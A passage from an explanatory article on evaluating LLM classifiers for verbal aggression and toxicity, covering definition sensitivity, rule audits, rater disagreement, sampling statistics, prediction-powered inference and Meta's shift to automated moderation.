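| General toxicity | 81.1% | 9.2% | +8.8 points | 85.0% |
| Toxicity in games | 76.4% | 13.3% | +13.1 points | 88.5% |

The models flagged more messages when the definition was broader. The Twitter definition excludes insults that don't target a group such as a race or religion, so it would allow "You are stupid", and the models flagged far fewer messages under it. They flagged far more under the definition for games, which includes sarcasm and veiled insults.

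The models' confidence barely changed, averaging 87.0% with no definition and between 85.0% and 90.6% with the wrong ones. Casanova and colleagues call this a calibration failure, but they later give a more reasonable interpretation. A confidence score of 90% is conditional on the instructions, and the model cannot detect that someone pasted in the wrong ones. If a company accidentally used a hate-speech policy for its office chat, the classifier would let most personal insults through, and its confidence scores would not reveal the mistake.

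Two of the paper's other conclusions are too strong. The first is that the choice of definition matters more than the choice of model, because changing the definition shifted accuracy by 17 points and changing the model shifted it by 5. The 17-point difference comes from one dataset, comments on Fox News articles. On the other four datasets in that comparison, accuracy varied by only 6 to 8 points across the wrong definitions. The second is that one wrong definition slightly outperformed the correct ones, with 82.6% against 82.0%. The 82.6% average leaves out the Fox News comments, which were among the hardest to label.

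The best definition may also differ between models. Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025) compared definitions of varying specificity on three LLMs in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*. They found that the choice of definition affected performance, but not in the same way for every model.

### Swapping one definition of hate speech for another

Any change to a prompt can change some labels, so a developer who edits a definition and sees different results can't be sure that the new rule caused them. In *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*, Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of changing the rules from the effect of changing the wording. They had each model label the same texts under competing published definitions of a concept and measured how often the labels differed, which they call definition sensitivity. They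 also reworded some definitions without changing the rules and measured how often the labels differed, which they call the paraphrase floor.

They tested six concepts, and definition sensitivity was higher than the paraphrase floor for all of them. These are the results for hate speech:

| Model | Labels changed by a competing definition | Labels changed by a paraphrase | Highest share labelled hate speech |
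|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.4% | 1.6% | 2.8% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 5.0% | 2.2% | 2.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.9% | 1.4% | 3.3% |

At least 95% of labels stayed the same when the definition changed. Nearly all of the texts, a random sample of a public dataset, were harmless under every definition, so this result doesn't show that the definition hardly matters.

Sonnet labelled between 4 and 20 of the 600 texts as hate speech, depending on the definition. Swapping the definition changed about 17 labels on average, almost as many as the number of texts Sonnet labelled as hate speech under the broadest definition. A few of the changes involved a third label, "indeterminate", which Sonnet used for at most 3 texts. Qwen used it for up to 31, so its 5.0% figure is less informative.

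The paraphrases changed about 8 of Sonnet's labels, which is also a lot compared with 20. So roughly half of the apparent effect of a new definition could come from its wording, or from chance, because Sonnet doesn't always give the same answer twice.

Suppose two definitions of verbal aggression each flag 30 of 1,000 office messages, but only 15 messages are flagged under both. The definitions disagree on 3% of the labels, yet half of the people facing a complaint under one would not face one under the other. A developer comparing definitions should therefore check how much the flagged messages overlap.

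Mamaev and colleagues had no reference labels, so their results show that the definitions changed the labels, but not whether the new labels were right. The best evidence that the models applied the rules comes from other concepts, where the definitions differ in one clear requirement. One definition of a protest requires three participants and another requires 50. All three models counted a demonstration by about a dozen people under the first definition and rejected it under the second, citing the minimum of 50. A stated reason doesn't prove what caused an answer, but the labels also changed in the right direction.

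The models weren't fully consistent, though. Two definitions of assassination differed only in that the stricter one required the victim to die, so any text that met the stricter definition also met the looser one. Of the texts the models accepted under the stricter definition, they did not accept 4.5% to 9.6% under the looser one. A developer can run a similar check without human labels. For instance, a model that flags a message under "explicit insults" should also flag it under "explicit or veiled insults".

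Sonnet also received up to 50 texts at a time, which caused an error in the fake news test. It gave all 50 texts in one batch the same label, then changed all 50 labels when it received the batch again. Sending messages in batches may be cheaper, but a developer should check that the labels don't depend on the batching.

### Definitions under the wrong names

A much harsher test suggested the opposite. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) kept a set of label names and definitions but shuffled which definition belonged to which name. Suppose the prompt attaches the definition of a march to the name "rally". For a report about a march, a model that follows the definitions should answer "rally", while a model that keeps the original pairing will answer "march".

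The table shows the average results for Mistral-7B, a small model, over ten shuffles of each set of definitions.

| Texts | Followed the new pairing | Kept the original pairing | Neither |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| US news about protests | 11% | 56% | 33% |
| Reports of political violence in Pakistan | 13% | 21% | 66% |
| Sentences from party manifestos | 3% | 30% | 67% |

The model's answers fitted the original pairing more often than the new one on all three sets of texts, but on the second and third sets, most fitted neither. Many of its answers therefore reflected confusion rather than the usual meaning of the words. A larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, also followed the original pairing more often than the new one, which it followed about a quarter of the time on the first two sets and never on the third.

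These results seem to conflict with those of Mamaev and colleagues, whose models changed their labels when the definition changed. The age and size of the models may explain some of the difference, but the two experiments also tested different things. Mamaev and colleagues used competing definitions of hate speech, which only move the boundary of the category. The shuffled definitions left every boundary in place and required the model to use familiar words in the wrong sense. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that their test doesn't measure whether a model can learn new boundaries.

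A third experiment used the same version of Mistral-7B, and its results suggest that the kind of change matters a lot. In *Alignment Inertia*, Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026) asked Mistral and the small model Llama-3.1-8B whether a platform should remove posts, first without a policy and then with a lenient one. The lenient policy allows rude and vulgar posts, and even slurs, unless they dehumanise people because of characteristics such as race or religion. Of the posts that human raters had called offensive but not hateful, and that the models had marked for removal without a policy, Mistral allowed 82% under the lenient policy and Llama allowed 67%. So a small model that rarely applies a new meaning of "rally" can often apply a new boundary for what to remove.

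The comparison is rough because the tasks differ and Mistral had only two answers to choose from. The first prompt, as Barreto and colleagues print it, also calls every post a "health claim", which may have affected the initial answers. The shift was also incomplete, since the models still marked 18% and 33% of these posts for removal, although the policy presumably allows most of them.

A definition of verbal aggression that excludes harsh criticism of someone's work moves the boundary of a familiar category, and models can often follow such a change. A definition that departs further from the usual meaning, as SpeakSoftly's does by including commands, may have less effect than its author expects. Nobody seems to have tested this.

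Mishra and colleagues also found that when they gave the definitions new names but left the old names on the examples in the prompt, the models often followed the examples. Relabelling the examples to match raised F1 for the new pairing of names and definitions by 0.11 to 0.40. Models trained on the original labels kept the original pairing 5 to 29 percentage points more often than before training. A company that revises its definition of aggression should therefore also revise any examples in the prompt, and be careful with a model it has already trained on old decisions.

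### Is the fault in the model or in the rule?

When a classifier disagrees with the reference labels, the definition itself may be to blame. Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, propose an audit to find out before anyone rewrites the prompt. They first run the model on labelled texts, find the categories with the most suspicious errors, and check which other categories the model confuses them with. Then they read five to ten examples of each common error and sort them by cause:

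- If the written rule is clear and supports the reference label, the model made an error.
- If the rule is clear and supports the model's answer, or if very similar texts have different reference labels, the problem is in the reference labels.
- If the rule is ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory, and clarifying it wouldn't change what the category means, the problem is in the written rule.
- If the texts can't be sorted without a new decision about what the category should include, someone with knowledge of the subject has to make that decision.

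Tai and Li revise the rules only for the third cause, and only when most of the examples they read point to the same clause. Finally, they test the new wording on texts they did not use in the revision.

In one application, Llama-3.3-70B sorted reports of political violence in Pakistan into twelve categories. The rule for assassination required someone to target the victim deliberately, but a later sentence extended the label to any body found with bullet wounds. Tai and Li revised the rule to require that the report show the killer singled out the victim. They moved unexplained deaths to the category "other" and defined that category more clearly. On new texts, the F1 for "other" rose from 0.43 to 0.54, while the average over all twelve categories hardly changed.

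They did not change the rule to fix another frequent error. Reports of security forces destroying suspected militants' hideouts were sometimes labeled as attacks on civilians and sometimes as attacks on combatants, with no clear difference between the reports. Rewriting the rule to match these labels might have raised the score, but it wouldn't have made the rule better.

A revised definition that helps one model can hurt another. Tai and Li used Gemma's errors to clarify a different set of rules, about politicians claiming credit. The clarification raised Gemma's F1 on the affected category by 0.044 but lowered Llama's by 0.029. Developers should therefore repeat the test when they replace the model, even if the definition stays the same.

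The audit needs reference labels, which may be scarce at first. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) instead looked for vague rules by checking where six LLMs disagreed when labelling the same tutoring transcripts. Experts labelled some of these cases and explained their reasons, and an LLM used the explanations to revise the rules. Models were 64.9% accurate with the new rules, compared with 57.8% with rules that experts had spent six months revising by hand. However, the method can miss a bias that all the models share. All seven LLMs that Yue and Vance tested over-flagged comments with "you", so looking for disagreement between them might not have exposed the problem.

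### Repairing one vague clause

An invented example shows how the audit might work for verbal aggression. A company gives its classifier this definition: "Verbal aggression is a message that attacks the other person. Flag insults, threats and hostile criticism." When tested on labelled messages, the classifier flags many whose reference label is "acceptable". The developer reads ten of these false alarms, four of which are shown below.

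| Flagged message | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| "You didn't book the van and I'm furious." | The written rule, because "hostile criticism" could mean any angry criticism |
| "Can you book the van today?" | The model, because nothing in the definition covers a polite request |
| "Only an idiot would forget the van." | The reference label, because the message is an insult |
| "Nobody in your department can plan anything." | An open decision about whether insulting a group the recipient belongs to counts |

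If six or more of the ten resemble the first message, the clause about hostile criticism is worth revising. The definition already limits verbal aggression to attacks on a person, so the developer can clarify the clause without changing the concept:

- Before: "Flag insults, threats and hostile criticism."
- After: "Flag insults and threats. Flag criticism only if it attacks the other person's character, ability or worth. Angry criticism of something the person did, said or made is acceptable."

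The new clause gives the model a condition to check and covers the case that caused the problem. Adding "Don't be too sensitive" would probably also have lowered the number of flags, but without specifying which ones to drop.

The developer then needs new messages to test the change. By Tai and Li's rough rule, a revision that causes no new errors has to fix about eight before the improvement is likely to stand out from chance. So if the error affects a share p of the messages, the test needs about 8 / p messages. For example, if 4% of acceptable messages are angry complaints that the classifier wrongly flags, the developer needs about 200 acceptable messages. This is a minimum, because a real revision will probably fix only some of the errors and may cause others.

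The test also needs enough attacks to show whether the revision causes new misses. For example, the model might now miss "You forgot the van again, which is what I get for relying on you" because it criticises something the person did, even though it also attacks their reliability. It is also worth testing a paraphrase of the new clause, as Mamaev and colleagues did. If the paraphrase changes about as many labels as the revision itself, the improvement may be due to lucky wording.

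If the classifier still flags "You didn't book the van and I'm furious" after the revision, the problem is probably the model, since the rule is now clear. Adding another sentence to the definition may not help much, just as telling Haiku that direct address isn't toxic did not remove its bias against "you". The developer would do better to try the same definition with a different model.

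## Testing a classifier before it is used on people

A company has to test a classifier on its own messages before using it, because error rates measured on other messages often don't carry over, as with ToxiShield's detector. The test has to start with human judgements, and the company must decide whose judgement counts as correct before it can count errors.

### Who should judge the messages

Suppose Priya writes "Nice of you to join us" when Tom arrives late to an online meeting. Priya knows whether she was joking, and Tom knows whether the message hurt him. A stranger given the written definition can judge whether the message attacks Tom, and has no stake in the answer.

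If the classifier will report people to an employer, strangers should supply the reference labels, because they can apply the same definition to everyone. Senders have a reason to deny an attack, and recipients may count fair criticism as one. But strangers labeling a message from Priya to Tom won't know that Tom was late because his child is ill, or that Priya knew this. They should see the thread and short notes in which Priya and Tom each explain what the message referred to. The classifier won't have those notes, but its verdict should still count as an error if they show it to be wrong.

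For a tool that privately suggests rewordings, like SpeakSoftly, Tom's judgement matters more, since the purpose is to keep people from hurting each other by accident. Recording all three judgements separately is still worthwhile, because a classifier can match the strangers' judgements perfectly and still miss most of what recipients experience as attacks, which an average would hide.

A change in how reviewers label messages can also look like a change in how users behave. In Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), the measured prevalence of bullying and harassment on Facebook rose. Meta attributes the rise largely to better reviewer training and new review procedures, which affected how reviewers labelled the samples. A company that compares two months or two classifiers should therefore keep the labelling instructions and the pool of raters the same.

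One rater per message is too few. Yue and Vance simulated how the number of raters affects estimates of conversation trends. With one rater per comment, the margins of error were 53% wider than with settled labels, and with a majority vote of three they were 16% wider. Adding two more raters only when the first three disagreed brought this down to 7%, and used an average of 3.6 raters per comment. Adding raters only after a disagreement seems a sensible default for other tests too.

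### Messages that divide the raters

Even five careful people will split three to two on some messages. Lu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Capabilities of Large Language Models in Detecting Offensive Language*, tested twelve LLMs on 10,753 tweets, many about US politics. Five trained raters labelled each tweet, and the majority's answer was the reference label. The table shows accuracy for the six commercial models and for GPT-4o, the best of them. The last column is calculated from how the raters split. In a three-to-two split, a rater picked at random from the five matches the majority 60% of the time.

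| Raters who agreed | Six commercial models, average | GPT-4o | One of the five raters |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All five | 88.3% | 94.0% | 100% |
| Four | 71.9% | 80.7% | 80% |
| Three | 57.4% | 59.9% | 60% |

As Lu and colleagues conclude, models struggle with tweets that divide people. The low accuracy mostly reflects the lack of a clear answer, since GPT-4o matched the majority on those tweets about as often as the raters themselves did. The comparison slightly favours the raters, because each of them helped to form the majority. In a smaller test set, adding labelled examples to the prompt raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the most divisive tweets only from 60.9% to 63.9% at best, which also suggests that there isn't much left to learn. The errors on unanimous tweets are more worrying, because the models' labels differed from those of all five raters.

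The models also tended to flag tweets as offensive. When three raters called a tweet acceptable and two called it offensive, the models flagged it 54% of the time. Raters split three to two on 28% of the tweets in this dataset.

If a model were less confident on these tweets, a company could send the doubtful ones to a person. To measure confidence, Lu and colleagues ran each model on the same tweet at five settings of temperature, which controls how random the output is, and took the share of "offensive" answers. If three of five raters called a tweet offensive, the ideal share would be 0.6. GPT-4o's mean squared error, the average squared gap between its share and the raters' share, was 0.05 on unanimous tweets and 0.19 on the most divisive ones. On the divisive tweets, a model whose answers always split evenly would score 0.01, and a model that gave the same answer at every temperature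 and matched the majority 60% of the time would score 0.24. GPT-4o's score is much closer to the second, so it mostly gave the same answer regardless of temperature.

Lu and colleagues call this overconfidence. I wouldn't give that word much weight, because a person asked five times would probably repeat their answer too. But a company clearly can't find the doubtful messages by asking one of these models the same question again.

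Comparing the answers of several models may work better. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, compared 13 LLMs, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, with three human coders on texts from 14 political science studies. Recent models agreed with the humans about as often as the humans agreed with each other, and the models disagreed most about the texts that also divided the humans. The three coders were the researchers themselves, and the texts weren't private messages, so the method still needs to be tested on verbal aggression. Comparing models also can't reveal errors that they all share, such as the bias against "you".

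Removing the disputed messages from the test would make the classifier look more accurate than it is, since it will have to classify such messages in use. It is better to keep them and report error rates separately for messages on which the raters agreed and for the rest. If many of the splits come from the same vague clause, the audit described for written definitions can find it. Nakamura and colleagues confirm that clearer instructions raise agreement among people and between people and models. Some messages will stay disputed, and nobody should face a complaint over one of those solely because a classifier flagged it, when two people in five would call the message acceptable.

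### Sampling from the real setting

The test messages should be a random sample from the place where the company will use the classifier. Otherwise precision will be misleading, as it was for the YouTube comments, where attacks were unusually common.

Suppose the classifier flags 500 of 10,000 messages. Reviewers read all 500 and find that 160 are aggressive. Any misses must be among the other 9,500, so the reviewers also read a random 500 of those and find that 4 are aggressive.

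| | Messages | Reviewed | Aggressive among those reviewed | Estimated aggressive in total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 500 | 500 | 160 | 160 |
| Not flagged | 9,500 | 500 | 4 | 76 |

The last figure scales up the 4 to the whole group: 4 / 500 × 9,500 = 76. This gives:

precision = 160 / 500 = 32%

recall = 160 / (160 + 76) = about 68%

The false-positive rate is about 3.5%, because 340 of the roughly 9,764 acceptable messages were flagged.

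The precision figure is fairly reliable. It is exact for this batch, and if later messages are similar, their precision should be around 28% to 36%. The recall figure is much less certain because it depends on just 4 missed messages found in a sample of 500. At the usual 95% confidence level, the true share of missed messages could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 2.0%, or between 21 and 193 of the 9,500, so recall could be anywhere from roughly 45% to 88%.

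Changing one doubtful label noticeably shifts the estimate. If the reviewers decided that one of the 4 unflagged messages they had labeled aggressive was not, estimated recall would rise to 74%, and if they added a fifth, it would fall to 63%. Reviewing 2,000 unflagged messages instead of 500 and finding 16 aggressive ones would leave the estimate at 68% but narrow the range to about 57% to 79%. Halving the uncertainty this way takes four times the work and is tedious, but with only 500 messages reviewed, a company can't tell whether it misses an eighth of the attacks or more than half of them.

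These ranges assume the messages are independent. If one person wrote 60 of the 160 aggressive messages, they contain less information than 160 independent messages would. It is safer to sample whole conversations from many people, and to calculate the margins of error by repeatedly redrawing conversations instead of single messages. Yue and Vance similarly redraw whole news articles with their comments.

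### Separate error rates for the difficult kinds of message

A random sample will contain few sarcastic attacks and perhaps few messages in a minority dialect, so the overall error rate can be low even if the classifier is often wrong about these messages. For example, if 5% of acceptable messages are blunt requests, and the classifier flags 40% of those and 1% of the rest, its overall false-positive rate is only about 3%.

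The company therefore needs extra examples of each difficult kind, scored separately from the random sample. The number needed depends on how small an error rate it wants to rule out. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent examples is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3 / n, so an error rate of about 3 / n is still plausible after no errors in n examples.

| Examples without an error | Error rate that is still plausible |
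|---:|---:|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If a classifier flags none of 300 acceptable blunt requests, that is a good result, but its false-positive rate could still be near 1%. In a company where people send 20,000 such requests a month, that would mean up to 200 false alarms. A test with 30 examples, about as many as a developer might write in an afternoon, would rule out very little.

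Comparing two groups takes even more messages. If the classifier really flags 5% of acceptable messages in one dialect and 10% in another, the company needs roughly 430 acceptable messages in each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 100 in each, it would often miss the difference and wrongly conclude that the classifier treats both groups alike.

Paired edits can find the cause of an error with fewer examples, because the two versions of a message differ in only one respect. These are invented pairs for the five kinds of message:

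| What changes | One version | Other version | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | "I agree with you about the rent." | "I disagree with you about the rent." | Pass both |
| Bluntness | "Could you send me the file by noon?" | "Send me the file by noon." | Pass both |
| Sarcasm | "Thanks for all your hard work," after a colleague finishes a report | The same words, after a colleague has done nothing for a week | Pass the first, flag the second |
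| Dialect | "I don't have the file yet." | "I ain't got the file yet." | Pass both |
| Language | "Send me the file by noon." | The same request in Spanish | Pass both |

The two sarcasm examples use the same words in different situations, so the classifier has to see the thread. A classifier that flags both is as useless as one that passes both, but testing only sarcastic attacks would not reveal the false alarms. The dialect and language pairs also need matching attacks, because a classifier that understands a language badly can miss hostility as well as flag harmless messages. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, warns in *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* that weak language skills can lead to both too much enforcement and too little.

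Native speakers should write or check these versions, and raters should label both halves of each pair. A sentence that is polite in English may be curt when translated into Japanese, and might then need a different label.

A few labels will change at random. When Yue and Vance reran Claude Haiku on the same comments in a later batch, 2.4% of the labels changed. Random changes should go in both directions about equally often, so a large imbalance suggests a real effect. If the classifier flags only the "disagree" version in 24 of 300 pairs and only the "agree" version in 6, disagreement is almost certainly causing flags. If all the changes go the same way, six are enough to suggest a real effect, because that would happen by chance only about 3% of the time.

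### How kappa can be high and the trend wrong

Some companies won't act on individual messages. They may only want to know whether aggression is rising, or which team has the most of it. Yue and Vance prove that even a classifier with a very high kappa may not be good enough for this.

Kappa depends on how many messages the classifier flags correctly, flags wrongly and misses, but not on where those messages occur. Suppose two teams each send 5,000 messages, including 500 aggressive ones. The classifier catches 910 of the 1,000 aggressive messages and wrongly flags 90 acceptable ones, so it agrees with the reference labels on 98.2% of messages. Chance agreement is 82%, so kappa is 0.9 however the errors are divided between the teams. That is higher than most human raters achieve with each other when labelling verbal aggression.

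Suppose all 90 false alarms are in team A and all 90 misses are in team B. The classifier flags 590 messages from team A and 410 from team B, so team A appears 44% more aggressive, although the two teams are equally aggressive. If the errors were reversed, team B would appear 44% more aggressive, and kappa would still be 0.9.

The proof applies the same idea to the depth of replies in a thread. The measured rise in toxicity with depth is steepest when the false alarms are on the deepest non-toxic comments and the misses are on the shallowest toxic ones. Reversing this gives the steepest fall. On the news comments, a classifier could have a kappa of 0.9, flag as many comments as the crowd did, and still produce anything from a fall of 1.30 percentage points per level of replies to a rise of 1.65. The crowd's labels show a fall of 0.12.

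These are extreme cases, and real errors are rarely arranged so badly. Among the classifiers Yue and Vance tested, those with a higher kappa usually distorted the trend less, and none with a kappa of at least 0.6 reversed its direction. But all the LLM settings they tested on the news comments had a kappa of 0.33 or less. Kappa is still useful for rejecting bad classifiers, but it can't establish that a comparison between teams is accurate. For that, the company needs each team's error rates.

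Correcting a trend with a classifier's overall error rates can make it less accurate. The standard correction divides the trend by recall minus the false-positive rate, which works if errors are equally common everywhere. For Haiku, this means dividing a rise of 0.93 points by about 0.46, which gives 2.02, even though there is no rise in the human labels.

### Combining model scores with human labels

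A better method, prediction-powered inference, uses the classifier to make predictions for every message and a random sample of human labels to correct them:

estimate = average prediction for all messages + average of (human label − prediction) in the sample

Human reviewers label an aggressive message 1 and an acceptable one 0. Suppose the classifier from the sampling example again flags 500 of 10,000 messages the next month. Based on the earlier results, the company predicts that 32% of the flagged messages and 0.8% of the others are aggressive, for a total of 236 messages, or 2.36% of all messages.

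Reviewers then label a random 1,000 of the 10,000 messages and find 35 aggressive ones. The classifier had flagged 60 of the 1,000, by chance slightly more than the expected 50. The predictions for these 1,000 messages add up to 60 × 0.32 + 940 × 0.008 = 26.7, which is 8.3 fewer than the reviewers found. Adding this correction of 8.3 per 1,000 gives 2.36% + 0.83% ≈ 3.2%.

The human labels alone would have given 3.5%. The combined estimate is lower because it corrects for the sample happening to contain too many flagged messages. It would be right on average even with a terrible classifier, because the human labels correct the classifier's errors, but more labels would be needed for the same accuracy. The gain in this example is modest because the classifier's precision is only 32%. With the classifier, 1,000 labels give an estimate about as accurate as 1,250 labels would give without it.

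Threadsafe, the method that Yue and Vance propose, uses the same kind of correction but chooses more carefully which comments people should label:

1. The classifier and some cheaper classifiers score every comment.
2. People label a small pilot sample.
3. A statistical model learns to predict the human labels from the scores and from each comment's place in the conversation.
4. In four rounds, the method draws more comments for people to label. It favours comments that have a large influence on the trend and whose labels are hard to predict, and it updates the model after each round.
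5. The final estimate adds up the predictions for all comments and corrects them with the human labels. Each correction counts more if the comment was unlikely to be chosen, so a comment with a 1 in 20 chance stands for 20 comments.

In the fourth step, a comment's chance of selection is roughly proportional to its influence on the trend multiplied by √(p × (1 − p)), where p is the predicted probability that people would call it toxic. This square root is 0.5 when p is 50% and about 0.1 when p is 1%. If two such comments influence the trend equally, the method is about five times as likely to select the one at 50%. The method also selects some comments at random, in case predictions close to 0% or 100% are wrong.

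Yue and Vance tested the method on collections that already had human labels, so they could check each estimate. A 95% interval should contain the correct answer 95% of the time. With 250 human labels, Threadsafe's intervals contained it about 95% of the time on average. Intervals from PPI++, a refined version of prediction-powered inference that samples uniformly, contained it 89% of the time, and only 55% in the worst case. For the trend with reply depth, 1,000 labels gave a typical margin of 0.54 points, which was small enough to rule out Haiku's false rise, but even 8,000 labels were too few to distinguish the crowd's slight fall from no change.

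Both methods estimate how the human raters would label everything. Neither method corrects the raters' biases, so if the raters are unfair to a dialect, the estimate will be too. Threadsafe also sends raters more of the comments that are likely to be toxic, which makes their work more unpleasant.

Also, neither method corrects the classifier's verdict on an individual message. The company in the example would know that about 3.2% of its messages are aggressive, but not which ones. The classifier would still flag the same 500 messages, and an accurate company-wide rate would not help a person whose blunt request is among them.

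### A silent trial, then limited use

A classifier that passes these tests can move on to live messages, but at first nobody should act on its answers. In a silent trial, it labels messages as they arrive and only the testers see the results. They can repeat the sampling calculation every month. The trial may reveal problems that stored messages didn't, such as replies the software can't read, or false alarms on people who quote an insult to complain about it. It should include a stressful time, such as the weeks before a deadline, when people write differently.

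Even in a silent trial, the testers will be reading other people's messages, so the people who write them should know about the trial and agree to it.

The trial can't show how people will behave once a flag has consequences. Some may stop making fair complaints, and others may learn to phrase their attacks politely. The next step should be small and easy to reverse, such as private suggestions for a few teams that volunteer. The classifier in the sampling example shouldn't go beyond that step, because about two in three of its flags are wrong.

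If a better classifier leads to reports, a person should check each flag first. Reviewers should also see some unflagged messages, without being told which are which, because a reviewer who knows that the software flagged every message may start to accept its flags. The accused person also needs a way to appeal. The digital-rights group EFF recommends that human moderators decide appeals promptly and that users can explain the context, which the classifier often lacked.

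Appeals are a poor measure of the error rate, though. Suppose people appeal one in ten of the 340 false alarms in the example and win every time. The company would see 34 successful appeals out of 500 flags and might conclude that 7% of its flags were wrong, when the true figure is 68%. Misses don't lead to appeals. The company therefore has to keep sampling both flagged and unflagged messages after launch.

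It also has to repeat the tests when the model, the prompt or the surrounding software changes. A fixed set of labelled messages that nobody has used to improve the prompt makes this quick. If about 2% of the model's labels change between two runs of the same version, but 8% change after an update, someone should find out why before the new version goes live. Errors can also rise without any planned change. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), a bug more than doubled the number of false positives for a very brief period in late 2025.

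### Meta's 13% and the wrongful removals

Meta is replacing human reviewers with LLMs on Facebook and Instagram. By June 2026, LLMs had taken over about half of review requests, according to Financial Times reporting cited by Wallace (2026) in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings*. For some kinds of violation, Meta aims to automate at least 90% by the end of the year.

Meta told the Guardian that in its latest tests, its models made 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average and found 10% more actual violations (quoted in Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Employees told the same newspaper that the systems struggle with nuance, especially in languages other than English, and often take down posts that they shouldn't. They also said mistakes had become harder to fix. Meta rejected the criticism.

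The 13% figure comes from statements to newspapers. Meta's two main announcements of the change, both from March, describe the company's approach but give results only for particular problems. Meta (2026) reports that the new systems caught twice as much sexual solicitation as review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes a sensible procedure in which the company compares each system with its most experienced reviewers, deploys it only if it consistently does better than current methods, and keeps monitoring it afterwards. But neither announcement gives the number of test cases, the margins of error, or separate results for bullying or individual languages.

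Without those results, the average could hide a large problem. Suppose that human reviewers made 1,000 mistakes, half on sexual solicitation and half on bullying. If the models made 60% fewer mistakes on solicitation, they made 200 there. If they made 13% fewer overall, they made 870 in total, so 670 were on bullying, which is 34% more than the reviewers made. The even split is invented and nothing suggests that this happened, but the published figure would be the same if it had.

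The "13% fewer" figure also comes without the error rate it is measured against. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts "enforcement precision", the share of removals that are correct, at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. If human reviewers were wrong in 90 of every 1,000 removals, 13% fewer mistakes would leave 78. This estimate is rough because the 91% covers removals by software as well as by people. It does suggest that both Meta and its employees could be right, since a system can make slightly fewer mistakes than the reviewers it replaces and still remove a great many harmless posts. Meta reported in 2025 that less than 0.1% of all content was removed incorrectly, but that still allows up to 100 million wrongful removals for every 100 billion posts.

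The employees' reports are limited too, because they contain no error rates and people who are losing colleagues to a new system may be more likely to notice its failures. Some of the best-known cases this autumn may not involve a language model's judgement of a post. For example, Meta suspended the Instagram account of the protest coalition No Kings for about 90 minutes during a national day of action. Wallace reports that the company first blamed unusually high activity and then a security system that had detected an automated tool.

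It is also unclear which model the 13% describes. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* reports that Meta had been using Google's Gemini and recently told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. Results for one model can't be applied to the other without a new test. That article and Heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* both report that Meta trains its models on human reviewers' past decisions. A model trained this way may repeat the reviewers' mistakes, and a comparison with similar reviewers would then count those mistakes as correct.

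Descriptions of the appeals process also conflict. Meta says that people make the final decision when someone appeals the loss of an account, but *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reports that users can often appeal a wrongful ban only through more AI.
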